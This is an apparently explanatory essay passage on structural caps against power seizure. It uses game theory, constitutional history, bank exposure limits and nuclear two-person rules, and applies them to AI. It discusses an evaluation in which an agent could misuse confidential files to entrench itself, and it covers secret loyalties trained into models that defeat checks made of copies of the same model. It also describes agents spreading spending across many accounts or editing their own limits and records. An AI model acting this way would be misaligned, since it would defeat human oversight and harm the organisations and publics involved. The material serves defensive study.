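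The researchers should also disguise the test so that the agent doesn't recognize a textbook game. For example, the agent might manage purchasing for a chain of clinics and learn from ordinary emails and accounts that it could use a supplier's confidential files to gain lasting control of the company. The researchers could then reword the documents and multiply all the amounts of money by 1,000. Neither change should move the switching point.

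A lawful version of the scenario would help explain a refusal. Suppose the agent could make a legitimate takeover bid with the same odds and payoffs. If it made the bid at the predicted q but refused to misuse the files, it would probably be following a norm. If it refused to do either, it might just dislike risk or have misunderstood the odds. An agent that switched at the same q for every prize would be using a rule of thumb.

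The researchers could measure the effect of being tested by comparing an openly artificial version with a realistic one. If the agent breached more often in the realistic version, that would suggest that ordinary laboratory games understate the danger. A switch close to q* would show that the agent can weigh a lasting gain against punishment and will act on the result. Refusal to breach at every q would be harder to interpret, because an agent that wanted real power would have good reason to turn down a simulated chance.

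## Which limits can keep any one breach from being decisive?

If nobody can tell from a test what an agent would do with a real chance at power, one answer is to make sure it never gets one. A structural cap limits what any one actor can gain or control through a single act, whatever its motives. The payroll firm described earlier faced such a cap, because its banks held every transfer above $1 million until an employee confirmed it. The banks did not need to know whether the firm was honest. The hold would also work against a firm with no money to lose, the kind that a bond or a minimum-assets rule is meant to exclude. Unlike the plan to train risk-averse AI systems, it would work even against an actor with unlimited desires.

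In an article on seventeenth-century England, excerpted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast wrote that a ruler can convince people their property is safe either by building a reputation for responsible behavior or by accepting rules that leave no room to break commitments. They had "very seldom observed" the first, largely because rulers who ran short of money ended up breaking their agreements. In England the rules came with the revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament a central role alongside the Crown and made the courts independent of the Crown.

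### What a cap can change

A cap can reduce the prize (E), the chance of success (q), or the time before others can respond. Suppose a breach has a 30% chance of bringing permanent entrenchment, with C = 3, T = 5, P = 1, E = 10 and δ = 0.9 as before. The highest chance at which cooperating still pays, q*, is about 20%, so the player breaches. Any of three caps would change that:

| Cap | Chance of success | q* | Better choice |
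|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | Breach |
| The prize is half as large (E = 5) | 30% | 44% | Cooperate |
| A second barrier stops half of all attempts | 15% | 20% | Cooperate |
| Others have a 10% chance each year of removing the offender | 30% | 38% | Cooperate |

Barriers don't help against an offender who is sure to get past them. With these payoffs, such an offender would hold back only if the prize were worth less than about 2.8 per period or others had at least a 45% chance of removing it each year. Caps on the prize and on response time therefore matter most where an offender may be far more capable than the people who built the barriers.

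### Lowering the stakes of politics

Weingast applies the idea of a smaller prize to whole countries. Under his limit condition, a constitution lasts only if it lowers the stakes of politics. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that people who feel threatened by the government may support a coup to protect themselves. A constitution therefore has to protect whatever matters most to those with the power to overthrow it.

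In the earlier example of a very patient party, office was worth 10 per period and opposition 2, a failed power grab brought 0, and a successful one brought permanent office. Suppose a new constitution stops governments from seizing their opponents' property, so that office is worth 8 and opposition 4. This limit restrains a party that governs under the constitution, but a party that takes power by force can ignore it and still get 10 per period.

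| Chance of winning each later election | A grab pays above this chance of success, without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 92% | 76% |

The limits make a grab much less attractive to a party that expects to keep losing, but more attractive to one that nearly always wins, because that party gives up more under the constitution than it gets back. It would still need a high chance of success for a grab to be worthwhile, but a dominant party may also be more likely to succeed.

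Weingast illustrates high stakes with Chile under Salvador Allende, who was elected president in 1970. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Institutional Design of Sustainable Democracy*, Allende's government could carry out sweeping land reform without restraint, which led landlords to support General Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973. The example fits the theory, but the coup had other causes, and nobody can know whether landlords would have stayed loyal if the constitution had protected their estates.

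Pinochet's government later wrote its own limits, and *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime, an amnesty for the military, military control over its own budget and a guaranteed minimum of military spending. Such guarantees leave a dictator with less to lose by giving up power, and so may make a dictator more willing to do it. But they also reward the people who seized power, which makes a coup more attractive to the next general who considers one.

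Elites' constitutional privileges are not always permanent. In *Why elites sometimes undo their own constitutional privileges*, Albertus, Menaldo and Rojas-Vallejos model how an unexpected shock can make reform so popular that even a president who prefers the old rules joins in, hoping for concessions. They apply the model to Chile's 2021 pension reforms.

### How the early United States kept a balance, and lost it

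The framers of the US Constitution needed the slaveholding South to join, so they gave it several protections, which Weingast (2002) lists in *American Civil War Project*. The federal government had only the powers that the Constitution named, so laws on property, including property in slaves, stayed with the states. Three fifths of the enslaved population counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives. The Takings Clause of 1791 required the government to pay for any property it took. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that this clause was also meant to lower the stakes, for slaveholders among others.

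Weingast thinks that even together these provisions could not have protected slaveholders from a determined majority. An informal "balance rule" gave them more protection. By 1796 there were eight free and eight slave states, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850. Because every state has two senators, each section could veto national laws. Most Northern politicians therefore saw little point in attacking slavery, since the attempt would require sacrifices and fail.

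The balance failed in the 1850s, mainly because of economic and population changes rather than anyone's conduct. Rising slave prices made slavery uneconomic in the West, where new slave states would have had to form, while immigration made the North grow faster than the South. Attempts to admit Kansas as a slave state failed. Abraham Lincoln then won the 1860 election, promising to leave slavery alone where it existed. As Weingast puts it, slaveholders were losing a guarantee and getting a promise in exchange. Even if Lincoln kept his word, he could not bind the next president. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

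In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. The Civil War settled that issue, and self-enforcing democracy returned after the Compromise of 1877, though only for white men.

The cap therefore kept the peace for decades but harmed millions of enslaved people, who had no vote and no army. Under the limit condition, a constitution survives only if it protects the groups able to destroy it, whether or not they deserve protection. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, accept a trade-off between stability and majority rule, but argue that a constitution that quickly fails does nobody any good, a claim that someone enslaved in 1850 might have disputed.

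Most democratic constitutions fail. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of those adopted since 1789 last no more than about 16 years. The limit condition is a plausible reason, but the evidence for it is largely case studies, and after a coup it is easy to say that the stakes must have been too high. A stronger test would measure the stakes beforehand and check whether they predict which constitutions fail.

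### Limiting what one failure can cost

Banking regulators have a cap that they can measure exactly. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, and its *Large exposures* standard limits what a bank may have at risk with any one borrower or trading partner to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. This capital is mainly shareholders' money and is the first to absorb losses. A bank with $40 billion of it can risk at most $10 billion on one borrower or partner. If that borrower or partner suddenly fails, the bank loses at most a quarter of its capital and survives. The limit between two of the world's most important banks is 15%, or $6 billion in this example, because the failure of one could otherwise bring down the other.

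The standard also covers borrowers who split themselves up, as New York's taxi owners did. It treats counterparties as one if one controls another, or if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. A bank has to consider, for example, whether two borrowers depend on the same source for most of their funding. It must report any exposure of 10% of its capital or more, and tell its supervisor immediately if an exposure goes over the limit.

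The cap does not apply to governments, which are some of the largest borrowers. A bank can lend its own government far more than a quarter of its capital, and would then probably fail if that government did not repay.

The limit has a mixed record. An earlier Basel Committee document attributes the failure of Johnson Matthey Bankers in Britain in 1984, and the Korean banking crisis of the late 1990s, to concentrated exposures. It adds that, before the global financial crisis, banks did not always add up their exposures to a single counterparty consistently. Rules are now more uniform. The Basel Committee (2023) found American rules largely compliant with the standard, and the Basel Committee (2025) found the same of British rules. These reviews compare regulations with the standard, so they do not measure how many failures the cap has prevented.

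Barings, a 200-year-old London bank, shows what can happen when a supervisor relaxes a cap. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid losses that reached £827 million by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the Bank of England gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule in 1993, and then took almost two years to reimpose the limit (Hansard, 1995).

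Dubow (2020) explains in *2020 hindsight* that the concession removed the limit on the cash Barings could send to its securities business in Singapore. No such business had received a concession like this before, yet the decision never went to a committee of senior managers. Leeson's losses were twice the bank's capital, which implies that a limit of 25% of capital would have been about £100 million. By the end, Barings had sent £742 million. The official inquiry could not determine whether the delay in restoring the limit contributed to the collapse, and a determined fraudster might have found a way around the limit. But a limit gives little protection if one official can quietly waive it for a firm they trust.

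Barings also lacked the simpler safeguard of keeping trading separate from record-keeping. Leeson made the trades and ran the office that processed them, so he could hide his losses. The bank's internal auditors said in 1994 that he should not do both. The Singapore office replied that he had stopped, and nobody checked whether he had.

### Requiring more than one person, office or firm

Armed forces separate duties most strictly where one person could do the most damage. Under the American two-person rule for nuclear weapons, nobody may work on a weapon alone, and each of the two people present must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys together. If one officer in a thousand would launch without orders, both officers would do so in about one in a million pairs chosen independently.

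No American crew has ever launched a nuclear missile without authorization, but procedures for handling the weapons have failed badly. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews in turn had failed to make checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. People who know that others will also check may be less careful themselves. The two-person rule also does not bind the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

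Some constitutions apply the same principle to offices by staggering elections. American voters elect only a third of the Senate every two years, so a party that wins one landslide cannot replace the whole chamber. Hungary elects its single chamber all at once, and in 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats, which it used to write a new constitution. A party that needed two landslides in a row, with an independent 20% chance of each, would have a 4% chance of getting both. In practice the chance would be higher, since a party that has just won by a landslide is more likely than usual to win again. Staggered terms also give everyone else two years to see what the party does with its first victory.

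Dividing power works less well if one office can be used to take over the others. Helmke and Paine (2022) describe how a party with an advantage in one institution can capture others by using its legal powers to the limit. Restraint requires both parties to cooperate, so one party can start this "constitutional hardball" on its own.

Governments can also split up a company that has grown too powerful. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which dominated American refining, and it became 34 companies. In 1984 the telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies. Both separations were later partly reversed. Exxon and Mobil, both descended from Standard Oil, merged in 1999. By the end of 2006, one of the seven telephone companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. By then mobile phones and foreign oil producers had changed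 both markets, so the mergers may have been less dangerous than the original monopolies. But a break-up doesn't prevent later mergers, so someone has to keep deciding whether the pieces may rejoin.

### When separate checks share a flaw

The Senate example and the loading of the missiles both involve checks that are less independent than they look. Suppose an offender has to get past three barriers, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of the time a shared flaw opens all three at once, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is then

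0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

That is about fifty times as high. With E = 100, q* is about 2%, so the independent barriers deter a breach but the flawed ones do not.

| Barriers | Chance that all fail | Enough to deter if E = 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% | Yes |
| Three with a shared flaw | 5.1% | No |
| Ten with the same shared flaw | 5.0% | No |
| Two with the shared flaw, and a third without it | 0.6% | Yes |

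Adding seven more barriers of the same kind does almost nothing, but replacing one of the original three with a different kind is enough. If the prize were worth 1,000, q* would be below 0.2%, and only the three fully independent barriers would deter a breach.

If an organization runs all its checks on one AI model, those checks are likely to share a flaw. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to propose payments, another to approve them and a third to audit the accounts. The copies may have different instructions, but they all had the same training. If the wording of a forged invoice fools the first copy, it may well fool the other two. If someone has trained a secret loyalty into the model, all three copies have it.

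The company could not detect the flaw from its ordinary error rate. If each copy misses 10% of planted forgeries, the company may conclude that only one in a thousand gets past all three, but that holds only if the copies' errors are independent. To check, it would have to test the copies on the same forgeries and count how many get past all three. Even then, it could find only flaws that its tests triggered, and a secret loyalty might stay hidden until a particular person gave an order.

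Basel's rule on connected borrowers suggests counting two checks as one if they depend on the same model, even if they come from different suppliers. A human reviewer may provide a different kind of check, but not if the reviewer sees only a summary the model wrote or has to approve a thousand payments a day.

Adding suppliers can also increase risk. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 1% chance of delivering a model with a secret loyalty. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is about 3%, three times that of a single supplier. Three suppliers are therefore safer only if no single supplier's systems can do decisive harm. That condition is hard for armies to meet, since a coup may need only a few battalions.

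### Caps proposed for AI

Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups has the most detailed proposals for such limits. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent projects, and warns that separate contractors could still share a single point of failure if they all relied on one project's AI. It also proposes a chain of command in which no individual could control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one senior officer, and judges might also have a veto.

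Other proposals concern the AI companies. Models would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. Different teams would write the rules for a model's behavior, turn them into training data and train the model, so that no one team could easily corrupt it. Several people would review the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that any later tampering could be detected. Forethought admits that two colleagues could still conspire. It also wants separate human teams to stay in charge of each stage, because dividing the work would achieve little if one AI model did all of it.

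Outside auditors would then look for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Forethought cites, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Every team with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need much more access than a customer has. A real audit may also be harder than the experiment, because the teams knew they were looking for something and no company was trying to deceive them.

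Sharing access to the strongest models would stop a few people from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but it could also put dangerous tools in more hands. Forethought therefore treats abilities differently:

- Companies would normally share models that are good at strategy widely, including with rival political parties.
- Models that are good at hacking would go first to the people who defend critical systems.
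- Military models would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

Limits on what an agent may spend or change are simpler. Bank accounts and payment cards already have spending limits, but these do not limit the total a model can spend across many accounts. The earlier agent, for example, could reach $1 billion through 10 million accounts. If its spending were capped at $10 million an hour across all copies and the banks took six hours to react, it could take at most $60 million, however fast it worked. A limit on changes could also stop an agent from raising its own spending limit or editing the record of what it had done.

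Some of these measures are partly in use. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. Forethought noted in 2025, however, that the rules had not been designed to prevent coups. Government and independent testers examine some leading models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview early to defenders, and OpenAI has a central system for halting its models. But companies chose who got early access and how much the testers saw. The rules for armies are proposals, and Forethought does not report that any army has adopted them.

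### What caps cost, and who enforces them

Every cap prevents some useful acts along with the harmful ones. A bank at its limit has to turn away a good borrower, and a second signature delays honest payments too. These losses lower C in the entrenchment condition. If each player loses 0.5 per period to the caps, C falls from 3 to 2.5, and with E = 10 the ceiling on q* falls from 22% to about 17%. The caps then have to reduce the chance of success, or the prize, by enough to offset the lower ceiling.

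A rule that gives everyone a veto can be especially harmful. Before 1789, the American states could amend their shared constitution, the Articles of Confederation, only if all of them agreed. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) recounts how Congress asked in 1781 for a 5% tax on imports to support its borrowing, and Rhode Island alone effectively blocked the plan. The veto protected every state from the national government but left that government without a reliable income. The framers eventually abandoned the Articles.

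Many small breaches can also add up to a large one even if each stays under a cap, as in democratic backsliding. If a bank checks only transfers above $1 million, a thief can send a hundred transfers of $900,000. The Basel limit avoids this problem because it applies at all times to the sum of a bank's exposures to a counterparty. Small gains in power are much harder to add up, because no supervisor can measure how much of a limit a government uses when it replaces election officials or buys a newspaper.

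A capped organization may also lose ground to rivals without caps. Audits and separated duties take time, and Forethought accepts that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity. If a careful AI company fell behind a careless one, the cap would have shifted power to the less restrained company. The Basel Committee reduced this problem for banks by setting one minimum standard for all internationally active banks, while letting countries be stricter. It cannot force countries to comply, and relies on members' commitments and published reviews. Reputation therefore helps to enforce the cap, and this works reasonably well because no country could gain lasting power over the others by letting its banks lend too much to one customer. A country that dropped its caps on AI might hope to gain such power.

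A common enforcer could solve the problem, but it would need a great deal of power. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) models states that contribute to a shared good such as defense. Suppose each dollar contributed produces $1.10 of benefits, which the states divide equally, and all of them stop contributing forever if one shirks. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, this threat can keep up to 11 states contributing. With 12, each state does better to shirk, because it gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own dollar. A larger group needs a central government to punish shirkers, but one strong enough to do that may also be strong enough to exploit the states.

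The same applies to an agency that could shut down any data center to enforce limits on AI. A president who controlled the agency could use it against the companies that supplied a rival. Requiring a court's consent would help, though someone would then have to make sure the president obeyed the court.

Mittal and Weingast argue that citizens ultimately have to enforce the limits, by withdrawing their support together. As with elections, this requires limits clear enough for people to agree on when a government has crossed one. "No one person may command more than a tenth of the army's drones" would meet that standard much better than "AI must serve the public". But drones make citizens' support less necessary to a government, so such a limit has to be in place while withdrawing support still hurts the government.

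Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards before seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy chance arose. A government also can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people might resist because they would lose their share of control. A removable cap therefore helps mainly by adding a step, since the leader has to remove it first, which takes time and may alert the others.

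### Why voters sometimes remove the limits themselves

A leader may be able to remove the limits openly, with voters' approval. In December 1999, 72% of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and gave President Hugo Chávez more power. Similar changes won 64% of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) ask why people would vote to free their rulers from control.

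They argue that checks and balances make politicians cheaper to bribe. In their model, the poor majority elects a president who wants to tax the rich and give the money to the poor, but also to keep some for himself. He does both if there are no checks, but under checks the legislature stops him from keeping anything, so a bribe is worth more to him. Suppose his satisfaction is the square root of the money he has. A bribe of 1 then raises it from 0 to 1 if he has nothing, but only from 3 to about 3.16 if he already has 9. The rich can therefore bribe a president to tax them less more easily when he is under checks.

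Suppose redistribution is worth 10 to poor voters, and an unchecked president would steal 2 of it. Without checks, voters get 8. With checks, they get 10, unless the rich bribe the president, in which case they get nothing. So voters do better without checks if the chance of a bribe is above 20%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that voters are more likely to remove checks where inequality is high, because they have more to gain from redistribution.

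In all three countries, supporters of the changes argued that a rich elite controlled politics through the legislature and other institutions. This supports the idea that voters feared the elite. It is weaker evidence about bribes because, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, the presidents never argued in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to bribe.

The model also covers only one term, so voters who remove the checks do not risk losing later elections. Suppose an unchecked president had a 25% chance of becoming entrenched, in which case the poor would get 2 instead of 8. Without checks, the poor could then expect 6.5 on average, and they would do better to keep the checks unless the chance of a bribe were above 35%. Voters who overlooked that risk, or thought the elite was already entrenched, would still vote to remove them. Limits on a ruler are therefore more likely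 to last where other limits, such as rules on bribery and campaign money, stop the rich from using money to overturn what voters have chosen.
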